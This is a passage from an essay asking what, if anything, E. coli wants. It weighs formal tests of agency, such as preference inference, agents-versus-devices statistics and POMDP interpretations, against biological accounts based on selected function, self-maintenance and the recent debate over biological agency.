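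The same construction doesn't work for a cell that tumbles at random, because a random policy is never the only best one. Suppose the cell runs with probability 0.95 and tumbles with probability 0.05. If running gives it a 60% chance of success and tumbling gives it 50%, its overall chance is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 50% = 59.5%, and it would do better to run every time. If both give it the same chance, a cell that always runs does just as well.

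So there is a goal that completely specifies what the bubble does, but none that completely specifies what E. coli does. The trouble goes further if success has to come within a fixed number of steps. A cell that might run or tumble at any moment will then sometimes make the worse choice, unless neither choice is ever worse. Its policy can therefore be optimal only for goals that nothing it does affects, which excludes food. (Without a deadline there are a few exceptions, such as the goal of tumbling at least once, which the cell is certain to achieve sooner or later.)

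Perfect rationality may be too strict a standard. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) also considers policies that are the best within a limited class, such as those that need no memory. Its example is a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form of the puzzle, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses his turning. The best he can do is exit with a probability of one half each time, which gets him home a quarter of the time.

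E. coli has a memory of about four seconds and cannot steer, so some of its randomness might be the best policy available to it. To show that, we would have to decide which limits to take as given, and that choice alone can determine the answer. If we allow the cell no policy except the one it has, that policy is the best available for any goal.

The framework also ties an agent's beliefs to its goals. Because only the first success counts, an ideal agent ignores any possibility in which it has already succeeded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and that action A would bring another success, and a 10% chance that it has not yet succeeded and that only action B would help. It should choose B, as if it were certain that it had not yet succeeded. An observer who thinks E. coli wants to find food once should therefore describe it as acting as if it had found none, even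 in a rich broth.

McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't determine which interpretations are better or more natural. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real system by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that limits on memory and reasoning will help to choose between interpretations, but say they have only begun to study these limits.

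### Three planners and three rewards

To allow for mistakes, we can divide a policy into a reward, which gives each outcome a value, and a planner, which turns those values into actions, perhaps badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that we cannot recover the reward just by looking for the simplest explanation of what an agent does. E. coli is a convenient illustration because we can write its policy down.

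| Planner | Reward | Resulting description of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Usually chooses the action with the higher value | Food is good and tumbling is bad | It wants food and pursues it fairly well |
| Usually chooses the action with the lower value | Food is bad and tumbling is good | It wants to avoid food and is very bad at it |
| Follows the run-and-tumble rule whatever the reward | Nothing has any value | It wants nothing |

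All three give the same probability of tumbling after every history. If we reverse the sign of every value in the noisy model of the cell on the line and have the planner favour lower values by the same formula, the tumble rates do not change.

The first description can't be much simpler than the other two, though most people would choose it because it seems the most natural. Suppose the shortest computer program that produces the cell's policy is 100 bits long. Any planner and reward that together produce this policy must also take up about 100 bits or more, since otherwise running the planner on the reward would be a shorter program. The third description takes up only a few bits more than 100, because its planner is that shortest program and its reward is empty. The second is about as long as the first, since they differ only by two minus signs.

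This holds even for systems whose behaviour is easiest to describe in terms of a goal. If the shortest program for a chess computer is "find the move most likely to win", we can call that whole program the planner and say the computer wants nothing.

We need a further assumption to prefer the first description, such as that the planner is not perverse, or that we can find the planner and the reward as separate parts inside the system. E. coli may satisfy the second assumption, since if we changed only which molecule a receptor binds, the cell would presumably climb gradients of a different chemical by the same procedure. But the cell also senses with that receptor, so the change would affect what it detects as well as what it seeks. We could equally say that the altered cell wants what it always wanted and is now mistaken about where to find it.

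### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg aim to compare the two kinds of description statistically. They call something a device if we describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the goal it pursues, allowing for some mistakes.

They illustrate the difference with a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. For a thermostat, the rule and the goal are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game go, is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but we can state its goal in a few words. E. coli's swimming seems closest to the thermostat, since "tumble less when things improve" is about as short as "get to where there is more aspartate".

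To compare the descriptions, we list possible devices and possible goals and give each a weight. We then work out how probable the observed behaviour is under each description and take the weighted average for each list. If M_g is the average for agents and M_d the average for devices, and we start with no preference between the two, then

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues set up their experiments in a small grid world, where a triangle moves among coloured balloons. The triangle may be heading for one of four balloons, or it may be a device that reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. About 10¹⁴ such devices are possible, even counting only the deterministic ones.

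We can apply their formulas to the cell on the line. Suppose we watch it for 80 steps. It tumbles 3 times in the 60 steps it heads toward the food and 3 times in the 20 steps it heads away, which matches its average rates. The device has an unknown tumble rate for each direction, and each agent makes mistakes at an unknown rate. Before we watch the cell, we treat all values of these rates as equally likely.

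| Description of the cell | Probability of exactly this behaviour |
|---|---|
| Device with a separate tumble rate for each direction | 1 in 50 billion |
| Agent that wants to get nearer the food | 1 in 286 billion billion |
| Agent that wants never to tumble | 1 in 24 billion |

If food is the only goal on our list, the odds are nearly six billion to one that the cell is a device. The agent model does so badly because a cell that wanted food would usually tumble when heading away from it, and this one ran in 17 of 20 steps. If we add the goal of never tumbling and give both goals the same weight, the probability that the cell is an agent rises to 51%.

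If we watched for 800 steps and saw tumbles at the same rates, the odds would favour the device again, by about 1,500 to 1. But the result at 80 steps depended heavily on which agents and devices we listed. An agent that wants never to tumble and makes mistakes at a constant rate is no different from a device with a single tumble rate. The agent did well because we put it on the list of agents and left the equivalent device off the list of devices.

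Orseau and colleagues suggest avoiding such choices by including every description that a computer could run and giving shorter ones more weight. But they point out that the devices then include an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. Penalising computing time as well reduces this problem, but the agents' planning isn't counted, so everything may then look like an agent. As an example of a remedy, they suggest penalising goals twice as heavily, which would reduce the weight of a 10-bit goal from about one in a thousand to one in a million. The line between agents and devices then depends partly on the penalty.

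If a test for agents admits every possible goal, any deterministic device counts as a perfect agent for one of them. McGregor and colleagues say this casts doubt on whether such a test can distinguish agents from other things even in principle. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they never claimed an absolute distinction, since their probability that a system is an agent is explicitly subjective and depends on the observer's initial assumptions.

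The problem remains if we grade systems instead of sorting them. We might measure how directed a system is toward a goal by how much better the goal predicts its actions than a coin flip would. The cell takes the best action for getting food on 75% of steps, so that goal reduces our uncertainty from 1 bit per step to 0.81. It takes the best action for never tumbling on 92.5% of steps, so that goal reduces our uncertainty to 0.38. By this measure, the cell is more than three times as directed toward not tumbling as toward food. A bubble that grew on every step would be even more goal-directed, because the goal of growing would predict every action and leave no uncertainty.

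We could instead measure the improvement over the best prediction that ignores the system's circumstances. The bubble and the goal of never tumbling then both score zero. Wanting food scores below zero by itself. It improves the prediction only if we also assume the cell dislikes tumbling, and then by the 0.017 bits per step we calculated earlier. This baseline therefore separates the cell from the bubble, but by very little.

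### Consistency instead of prediction

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we already know everything about how a system works. They ask whether we can consistently interpret it as solving a POMDP, not whether doing so helps us predict what it does. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent must act to gain reward without seeing the full state of its surroundings.

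Biehl and Virgo call a system and an interpretation of it, taken together, an agent if they meet two conditions. The interpretation must be Bayesian and consistent, and the system's output must always be the best action given the belief that its current internal state stands for. In their sense, a system is therefore an agent only relative to an interpretation.

A simple thermostat passes the test. One of its internal states stands for the belief that the room is too cold and the other for the belief that it isn't, and in each state the thermostat does what someone who held that belief and liked warmth would do. E. coli fails for two reasons, which may be surprising because we saw that its signalling network has roughly the form of an optimal filter.

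Noise in E. coli's signalling violates the condition that beliefs follow exact Bayesian updating. CheA's activity fluctuates even when nothing in the water changes, so if this activity stands for the cell's belief about its direction, that belief changes without evidence. The cell also sometimes runs and sometimes tumbles at the same level of CheA activity. For both actions to be the best response to the same belief, the cell would have to be indifferent between them.

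E. coli still passes the test if we give it a problem in which nothing it does earns a reward and none of its evidence matters. Biehl and Virgo chose their assumptions to make the definition precise, not because they thought them realistic for living organisms, and they leave out approximate reasoning. They require only that beliefs be consistent, so the system may be entirely wrong about its surroundings. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting, though its actions exist only in the interpretation.

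### Would it behave differently if its actions had different effects?

Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test for agents, which they define roughly as systems that would change their policy if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its own definition on this one and describes it as concerned with how a system functions, not with whether it has experiences.

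We could try the test on E. coli by fixing cells to glass by a single flagellum, as Segall, Block and Berg did, and changing the aspartate around each cell according to which way its motor turns. Aspartate would fall whenever the motor turned counterclockwise, the direction it turns during a run, and rise whenever it turned clockwise. A cell that wanted rising aspartate, and could learn what its actions now do, would start turning its motor clockwise more often.

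The known chemistry suggests that E. coli would do the opposite. When the aspartate rises, the motor goes back to turning counterclockwise, so the cell cuts short the action that raises the aspartate. The methyl groups would adjust to the average concentration, but nothing in the pathway compares what the motor did with what happened next, so we should expect the cell to keep doing this for as long as it lives.

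A mutant with its responses reversed would be in the same position. Suppose the cell on the line tumbles with probability 0.15 when heading toward food and 0.05 when heading away. After 10,000 steps it will be about 5,000 units farther from the food, and nothing along the way will have changed its rule.

One of the mutant's descendants might acquire a mutation that reversed the responses again. It would then reach more food and could leave more offspring. We have some evidence that the policy that becomes more common in a population depends on what swimming achieves. In the competition that Keegstra and colleagues describe, normal cells lost to the mutants where swimming led nowhere better, but could win where there was a gradient to follow. The experimenters supplied both kinds of cell, so this shows selection between existing policies and not the origin of a new one.

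Kenton's test therefore gives different results for the cell and its lineage, unless we count how a system came about as part of the system. Biehl and Virgo note that the definition behind Kenton's method does take this into account. A finished thermostat will keep switching on the boiler even if somebody replaces the boiler with a cooler. But if switching on the boiler had always cooled the room, the designers would have wired the thermostat the other way round. If we count natural selection in the same way as this design process, both E. coli and the thermostat pass the test.

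The bubble fails even then, because bubbles grow as a result of the water's temperature and pressure, and nothing in how they form would have made them behave differently if growing had led to something else. This is a reason to treat bacteria and bubbles as different in kind, but it depends on the history of the bacteria rather than on anything the individual cell can do.

### Agency relative to a frame

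*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every test of agency depends on choices like these. It starts from an earlier definition with four conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in light of that goal. According to the paper, we can check each condition only after making a choice that the system itself does not determine. The paper calls a set of such choices a reference frame.

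E. coli, for example, adjusts its own sensitivity, a process biologists call adaptation. If any change in output counts as adjusting, the cell adjusts. But Kenton's test uses a stricter standard, which requires a change in the full rule linking the cell's history to its tumbling. That rule stays the same during adaptation, so the cell doesn't adjust by this standard.

Abel and colleagues make the same observation about goals as the critic who fitted utility functions to everything. A goal that assigns zero value to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, and one can say that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle from outside the system, such as simplicity or usefulness.

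Whether E. coli is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement, unlike a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. If we include only the aspartate concentration and the motor's direction, the water seems to control the cell. If we add the cell's energy supply and the proteins that link aspartate to the motor, the movement starts inside the cell. Kenton and colleagues say that what their method identifies as an agent depends on which variables are in the causal model.

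This argument shows that we have to make choices, but Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary. In physics, a train's speed depends on the reference frame, but we can convert speeds from one frame to another, and two trains that collide in one frame collide in all of them. Abel and colleagues have no such conversion rules for agency. They say they have neither rigorously defined reference frames nor proved their main claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Some choices may turn out to be better than others for reasons unrelated to the observer's taste.

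Abel and colleagues mention that someone holding a stick may or may not count the stick as part of himself, and they accept that drawing an agent's boundary elsewhere might just mean talking about a different system. That seems to be the case for E. coli. A single cell that keeps swimming away from food is a different system from a lineage that corrects the fault over many generations, so we can say without contradiction that the lineage adapts and the cell does not. A question about what E. coli wants therefore needs to specify the cell or the lineage.

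## Does evolution or self-maintenance settle what E. coli wants?

Natural selection shaped how E. coli swims, but nothing comparable shaped how a bubble grows. Some philosophers think this history settles what an organism's inner states are about and what they are for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's selected function. This is a fact about the past that would hold even if nobody had ever studied hearts.

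Other philosophers appeal to how a cell maintains itself now, rather than to its evolutionary history. A living cell must keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks. Either approach would give Wentworth the objective wants he hoped for if it picked out exactly one want.

### Bacteria with a compass

Much of the argument about selected functions concerns bacteria other than E. coli, aquatic ones containing a chain of magnetic crystals that turns the cell into line with the earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope down toward the north, so a cell that swims north along them also goes deeper. Fred Dretske, in *Misrepresentation* (1986), supposed that this helps the bacteria by taking them away from surface water, which has enough oxygen to kill them. He wanted to know how a state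 of an organism can be false, and the compass looked like a simple case, because the bacteria swim up into the oxygen if someone holds a bar magnet the wrong way round nearby.

Whether the bacteria have made a mistake depends on what the pull on their crystals indicates. There are at least four possible interpretations, and all four are correct in the bacteria's home waters on an ordinary day.

| What the pull might indicate | Bar magnet held the wrong way | Cell moved to the southern hemisphere | Oxygen stirred into the deep water |
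|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the local magnetic field | Right | Right | Right |
| Magnetic north | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Deeper water | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Water poor in oxygen | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

We can't choose a row by selection alone. The ancestors of these bacteria followed the field, which took them deeper, which took them away from oxygen, which let them survive and divide. Every step helped the crystals spread. Jerry Fodor, who rejected using selection to explain what mental states are about, raised the same problem using frogs, which snap at flies but also at small black pellets. If every small black thing that flew past their ancestors was a fly, a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small black things would have eaten equally well.

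Defenders of selected functions can exclude some candidates. Elliott Sober described a toy with a series of sieves that let only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, but the toy selects for small balls and not for green ones, because colour doesn't affect whether a ball fits through the holes. Similarly, deep water is dark, but if darkness did nothing for the bacteria, the crystals are not for leading them into the dark. This doesn't distinguish north from depth, or depth from oxygen, since each contributed.

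Dretske accepted that a signal in so simple a creature can always be read in the most cautious way, as being about only the local magnetic field. On that reading the lured bacteria make no mistake. He thought that what a signal is about becomes definite only in an animal that can learn new signs of the same thing, because the possible signs are then endless and have only that thing in common. E. coli doesn't seem to qualify, because its genes fix what its receptors respond to. By Dretske's standard, selection doesn't establish a definite want in E. coli, only which chemicals affect its receptors.

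Ruth Millikan replied in *Biosemantics* (1989) that to decide what a signal represents, we should look at the part of the organism that uses it, not the part that produces it. The swimming machinery of a magnetic bacterium does its job only if the magnetic pull points toward oxygen-poor water, and it would work just as well if the crystals pointed that way by accident. So the pull represents the direction of oxygen-poor water and nothing else, and the lured bacteria are wrong about where that water is.

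If we apply this to E. coli, climbing a gradient helps the cell only when there is something useful at the top. A drop in CheA's activity would then mean roughly "better feeding ahead", and a cell climbing toward methyl-aspartate would be mistaken. Millikan later argued that simple signals like this both describe and direct, so that "food that way" and "go that way" are one message, with no separate belief and want. That fits our difficulty in separating a receptor's role in sensing from its role in seeking. It also gives E. coli a single want, at least when it swims.

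But the reasoning doesn't obviously stop at food. The climb benefits the cell only if the water at the top is also free of poison and the cell can take up what it finds there. If we include everything that has to go right, the content becomes "good conditions for reproduction ahead", and signals in quite different organisms start to have the same content. Karen Neander preferred to tie content to what the sensory system has the function of responding to, so for her a frog's visual signal is about something small, dark and moving. On her approach, E. coli's signal from Tar would be about aspartate. A cell climbing toward the decoy would still be mistaken, but about which molecule it had met rather than whether it could eat it.

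Biologists have since found that many magnetic bacteria need a little oxygen and combine the compass with an oxygen sense to stay in a thin layer that has the right amount. In 2006, Sheri Simmons and colleagues even reported bacteria in the northern hemisphere that swim toward magnetic south. Millikan can accommodate this by changing "no oxygen" to "the right amount of oxygen". But then we have to know how a species' ancestors lived before we can say what its signals are about. Biologists are still puzzled that E. coli's strongest attractants are not its best foods.

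### Lactose now, maltose later

The maltose genes are a clearer case. As E. coli travels down the gut, it tends to meet the sugar lactose before maltose. Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2009 that lactose also makes the cells switch on genes for using maltose. Those genes don't help the cells use lactose, so switching them on early is wasteful unless maltose follows. When the researchers let E. coli evolve for hundreds of generations on lactose without maltose, the early response faded.

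This is good evidence that the early response had lasted because of what usually came next. Dretske's cautious reading looks strained here, because it is hard to describe the response's function without mentioning maltose, which is not there yet. It remains open whether the signal is about maltose, another source of energy or a later stretch of the gut. What selection has made fairly definite is closer to a belief than a want, since the cell prepares for maltose whether or not it wants maltose.

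### Frozen-in approximations

Wentworth would object that his thought experiment was about the cell's "frozen-in" approximation to what evolution favours, not reproduction itself. The two differ most clearly when the surroundings change. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) describes insects that lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. The insects do this reliably, although evolution did not favour it.

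So it would be wrong to say that these insects simply want to leave as many offspring as possible. But we can still describe them either as wanting to lay eggs in water and being mistaken about the car, or as wanting to lay eggs on a certain kind of flat surface, which the car has. As long as such surfaces were nearly always water, selection would not have favoured one of these wants over the other.

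The same happens with E. coli. We could take the frozen-in approximation to be a liking for food, for aspartate or for whatever lowers CheA's activity. Someone trying to satisfy the cells on the slide would give them sugar if they want food, but could give them methyl-aspartate if they want CheA to be less active. Wentworth's distinction rules out maximum reproduction as the cell's own want, but doesn't decide among the other candidates.

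DiFrisco and Gawne instead argue that the insect's egg-laying mechanism is directed at anything only because of past selection, so its failures don't show that the insect has a goal of its own. They seem right about where the mechanism came from, but it doesn't follow that the mechanism still tracks reproduction, and Wentworth's point is that it may not.

### Cells that burst

So far we have assumed that the want, whatever it is, belongs to the individual cell. This is hard to maintain for some strains of E. coli, which carry genes for a colicin, a toxin that kills closely related bacteria, and for a protein that protects carriers from it. A cell typically has to burst to release the toxin. A small minority of carriers do so, especially when their DNA is damaged, and the other carriers survive.

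Such a trait can spread if it helps the surviving carriers enough to make up for those that burst. Suppose that 1,000 carriers share a patch of food with competitors, and 10 of them burst, leaving no descendants. If the toxin frees enough food for each of the 990 survivors to leave 2% more descendants than it otherwise would, the carriers leave as many descendants as 990 × 1.02 ≈ 1,010 cells would have left without the toxin. They would break even if each survivor left just over 1% more.

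But the gain has to reach other carriers. Lin Chao and Bruce Levin showed in 1981 that toxin producers could spread in a stirred liquid only if they were already fairly common. In soft agar, where a cell's neighbours are mostly its relatives, they could spread even when they started out rare.

A bursting cell is not pursuing its own growth or survival. The selected function of bursting is to release a toxin, colicin, that helps other carriers of the same genes. If we infer wants from selected functions, the want seems to belong to the family of cells. It could also belong to the plasmid, a small ring of DNA that usually carries the colicin genes and that the cell copies separately from its chromosome. A cell that loses the plasmid eventually loses its protection against the toxin too, and relatives that still carry the plasmid may kill it. This helps the plasmid persist, whatever the effect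 on the cell's other genes.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha says he thinks it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent when its evolved traits work together toward one overall goal, a property he calls unity of purpose. If selection has shaped some of its parts for conflicting ends, it makes less sense to talk about what the organism is trying to do. An E. coli without plasmids or viruses in its DNA meets this condition fairly well, because its receptors, motors and enzymes mostly serve the same end. Its one want is fitness, defined broadly enough to include helping relatives. A cell that carries a colicin plasmid meets the condition less well. Okasha regards this way of speaking chiefly as a useful method for reasoning about adaptation, so even the single want is not a discovery about the cell's psychology.

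Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for possible owners of goals. A thing passes if it could still maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place within its normal surroundings. A free-living cell would pass, but a human gene would fail because it needs a particular position in the nucleus, and a heart would fail because it would need a surgeon to reconnect it. If a thing works only in a fixed position within something larger, any goal belongs to the larger thing.

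E. coli's receptors fail this test, which is a reason not to credit them with a goal of keeping CheA quiet. The cell passes, a colony probably does, and a plasmid may. Bourrat and Barron count certain pieces of DNA as passing because they can copy themselves around a genome as long as the right enzymes are present, and a plasmid inside a cell is in much the same position. So the test rules out some possible owners of a goal but leaves more than one. These are only candidates, since Bourrat and Barron leave aside whether any of them really has a goal. They also consider only survival and reproduction, because other goals depend on the time span. For example, a cheetah's goal over the next minute is to catch a particular gazelle, while its goal over the next year is to have cubs.

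### When sugar becomes food

The alternative is to ground wants in what a cell must do to keep existing. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that a living thing is a system that continuously produces itself and the boundary between it and its surroundings. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Sims explains in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that they took autopoiesis to be necessary and sufficient for life, and thought that all living things have cognition. On this approach, a cell's needs don't depend on how it came about, so a cell that assembled itself by chance would have the same needs as one that evolved.

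Varela, and later Evan Thompson, illustrated the idea with bacteria swimming up a gradient of sucrose, ordinary table sugar. Sucrose has the same chemical structure whatever is living nearby, but it is food only in relation to a cell that can metabolise it. Varela and Thompson concluded that organisms bring meaning into a world of physics and chemistry, and that this meaning is not up to the observer.

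Sucrose is a poor example for E. coli, because K-12, the strain most laboratories use, lacks the genes for taking it up and splitting it, and so cannot grow on it. Many wild strains have these genes, as does the laboratory strain W. In a way this supports Varela and Thompson, since the same molecule is food for one strain and not for another, and we can find out which by trying to grow them. But it also shows that this kind of meaning can differ from what the cell senses and does, since sucrose is food for W if W can use it, even if W is not looking for it.

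In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo identified a gap in the original idea. Because a system either produces itself or doesn't, self-production can distinguish life from death, but it can't make one situation better than another for a cell that would survive both. He added a requirement he called adaptivity. The system must distinguish, at least some of the time, between changes that move it toward the limits of what it can survive and changes that move it away from them, and it must act to reverse the dangerous ones.

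In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned this into a definition of agency, which Abel and colleagues later drew on. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, and regulate its exchanges with its surroundings according to norms that come from its own need to keep going. E. coli does well on the first two conditions, because it builds its own membrane and powers its own motors, but the third is more difficult.

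E. coli's response to aspartate does not depend on whether the cell is starving, whereas energy taxis depends on the cell's own energy supply. If we apply Di Paolo's requirement strictly, E. coli wants something when it swims toward oxygen or glycerol but not when it swims toward aspartate, even though both responses run through CheA. In 2010, Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated a simpler cell whose metabolism controlled its tumbling. Such a cell could follow a food its ancestors had never met, and would not be drawn to a decoy it couldn't metabolize.

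One could relax the requirement so that a response need only help sustain the cell on the whole, as swimming toward aspartate usually does. But "usually" refers to the surroundings in which E. coli evolved, so this version again depends on natural selection. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* raises a general form of this problem for accounts that derive goals from self-maintenance. If a regulating system works partly independently of the processes that keep the organism alive, present self-maintenance does not determine what that system aims at, and we still need to explain where its goals come from. Chemotaxis is a clear example, because mutants without it do perfectly well in a stirred flask. The cell's need to keep rebuilding itself therefore cannot be what made it sensitive to aspartate and indifferent to glutamine.

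Self-maintenance can also conflict with selection. E. coli has a regulator, RpoS, that switches on protection against starvation, acid and other stresses but makes the cell somewhat less able to compete for food. Thomas Ferenci and colleagues found that when they kept cultures short of glucose, mutants with a damaged *rpoS* gene soon took over. These mutants were better at getting food but worse at surviving stress. If E. coli wants to stay alive, they had lost part of what helped them do so, but if it wants descendants, they had improved. The conflict is more extreme when a cell bursts to release a toxin, because the cell dies.

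Self-maintenance therefore gives E. coli one very general want, to keep going, which explains only some of its behaviour. That want gives it no particular reason to swim toward aspartate, and doesn't include reproduction unless we add that separately.

### Agents without minds

In *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency* (2013), Fermín Fulda argued that bacteria are agents but not thinkers, a view he developed in a longer article in 2017. He thinks both sides of the usual dispute wrongly assume that anything with goals must represent them. If that were so, E. coli would have to be either a thinker or a mere machine. Fulda instead thinks goal-directedness is a pattern in what the whole organism does. On his account, an agent reliably responds to its surroundings as opportunities to attain its goals.

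According to Fulda, every natural agent has biological goals, which are constrained by survival and reproduction. A cognitive agent can also pursue goals whether or not they are biological, as a person on hunger strike does, but E. coli cannot. A cell that swims toward methyl-aspartate acts against its own survival, but not because it has adopted another goal. On this view, E. coli has several wants, organized around survival and reproduction, but no picture of the world.

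It is less clear how to identify those wants from the pattern alone. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that animals reliably tend toward death from many starting points, and that most things reliably end up in contact with the ground, yet we don't call either outcome a goal. Fulda can answer that he means adaptive responses, but then he must explain what makes a response adaptive, and the obvious answer is selection. His later *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets a demanding standard for any such account, which must find a place for agency among natural causes and show that explanations cannot do without it.

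Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), denied that bacteria represent anything. He distinguished perception, which can be accurate or inaccurate, from sensory registration, in which a state merely varies with something outside the organism and has a use. Sims stresses that accuracy in Burge's sense differs from helping the organism to survive or doing what selection favoured. For example, an animal that flees from a hawk may be well adapted even if it has also mistaken ten shadows for hawks.

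Burge's test for perception was whether an organism can pick out the same property under changing stimulation, as we do when we see a door keep its shape while it swings open. He would class E. coli's sensing as registration, because nothing in the pathway separates the state of the water from the state of the receptors, even though the cell responds to a 10% rise in attractant in much the same way at quite different background levels. He thought animals as simple as spiders and their relatives might perceive. On his view E. coli has no world-model, and no wants if a want must represent what it is for. He did allow that simple organisms can act without representing, and in a 2009 article he counted the swimming of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism much larger than E. coli, as a primitive kind of action.

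Sims thinks this sets the bar by human standards. He proposes that representation comes in degrees, depending on how far into the future a state can be directed while still guiding behaviour. At the lower end are chemical states directed at conditions that the organism has not yet met but must seek or avoid to preserve itself. On that scale, the early response to maltose would rank higher than a tumble. On this view, E. coli can have something like expectations, but what they are about depends on what the organism needs, so the account faces the same problems as the appeal to self-maintenance.

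### A dispute over the word "agency"

DiFrisco and Gawne think biologists would do better to drop the claim, which they find in much recent work, that organisms direct themselves toward goals in a way that neither mechanism nor natural selection explains. They recognize two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other requires mental representation, and perhaps only a few animals with complex nervous systems have it. They see no third kind that bacteria, ferns and mammals all share. DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that agency is a psychological concept, and that using it in biology risks implying that all life has a hidden self-awareness.

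Biologists often call E. coli's switch from glucose to lactose a choice. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to say that the cell's chemistry has more than one stable state, and that the sugars outside help determine which one it settles into. A liquid heated from below can also settle into different patterns of flow, and nobody thinks it chooses between them. DiFrisco and Gawne would therefore say that E. coli has no wants, only adaptations that resemble wants. They challenge their opponents to show that agency sometimes implies goals other than those we would expect from selection, and that these goals lead to different predictions.

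They also say that attributing agency yields only "extremely basic" predictions, such as that an organism will avoid damage. But goals can yield more specific predictions. When Towbin and colleagues slowed the uptake of lactose, the assumption that E. coli grows as fast as it can correctly predicted how its enzyme levels would shift. Still, natural selection would be expected to favor fast growth, so the result doesn't meet their challenge. It supports using goals as a guide to prediction, but gives little support to the idea of an inner directedness that selection doesn't explain.

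In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the paper he is answering makes a category error. He concedes that some people offer agency as a rival to mechanism and selection, but says others mean a phenomenon that mechanisms produce and evolution brought about. Biologists still consider photosynthesis real even though it consists of light absorption and electron transfers. Saying that eyes are adaptive also doesn't explain how an eye works. Ball argues that adaptation likewise leaves open which way a hare will turn when a fox is chasing it, and that a theory of agency could describe how organisms weigh such things as hunger, danger and terrain.

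Ball is persuasive about the word but less helpful about wants. He agrees that it is a good question how we can attribute to an organism a goal it never reaches, and for the fox he answers it by pointing to circuits in its brain. As a simpler case, he describes phages, viruses that infect bacteria, as pursuing their hosts. But phages cannot swim and only drift until they bump into a bacterium, so there is no pursuit to explain. E. coli would have been a better example because it has a mechanism that links sensing to movement, though as we have seen, that mechanism is consistent with several goals. Ball also warns that saying all organisms choose on the basis of desires would go beyond the evidence.

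In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher David Resnik defend goals on practical grounds. They say that a goal exists whenever the methods we use for goal-seeking systems let us predict and control a thing well. They accept that there will always be chemistry underneath, and that some adaptations can be explained without agency. Their evidence comes mostly from tissues. They cite experiments in which a one-day treatment set off more than a year of leg regrowth in a vertebrate, and they argue that ideas about goals led researchers to results that knowing the molecules had not. At least for tissues, this answers the complaint that the idea of agency leads to no new results. But it gives up on grounding goals in facts that don't depend on an observer, since Levin and Resnik say outright that detecting agency is observer-dependent.

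They suggest judging an attribution partly by how much control it gives relative to the effort required. Someone who wants E. coli to gather in one corner of a dish can put a drop of methyl-aspartate there instead of steering every cell. By their standard, this is a reason to say that the cells want whatever acts on Tar. Someone who wants more cells in the dish has to feed them, and will do better to treat them as wanting food. Which want to attribute then depends on what the experimenter is trying to achieve.

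## Can a choice of model be right or wrong?

An experimenter who wants more E. coli in her dish is free to describe the cells as wanting methyl-aspartate, but if she acts on that description and gives them nothing else, they will starve. Her choice of model doesn't determine whether it works. Steiner's remark that we ascribe wants to E. coli for convenience needn't mean that any ascription will do. We also treat a ladder's weight as acting at a single point, its centre of gravity, for convenience, and anyone who misjudges where that point is may fall.

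### What a perfect physicist would miss

Dennett defends a position of this kind in *True Believers*, where he answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If Martians could use physics to predict everything people do from the motions of particles, they would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer doesn't need to attribute them to a thermostat. Our beliefs and desires may then seem to exist only for observers who can't do the physics.

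In reply, Dennett imagines the Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by phone, and predicting every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. The stockbroker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Dennett argues that if the Martians don't notice this, they have missed a real pattern, however accurate their predictions are.

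Someone who sees such patterns can predict from much less information. In Dennett's example, a person overhears one side of a phone call, in which a woman asks her husband to pick up wine on his way home with his boss. The eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

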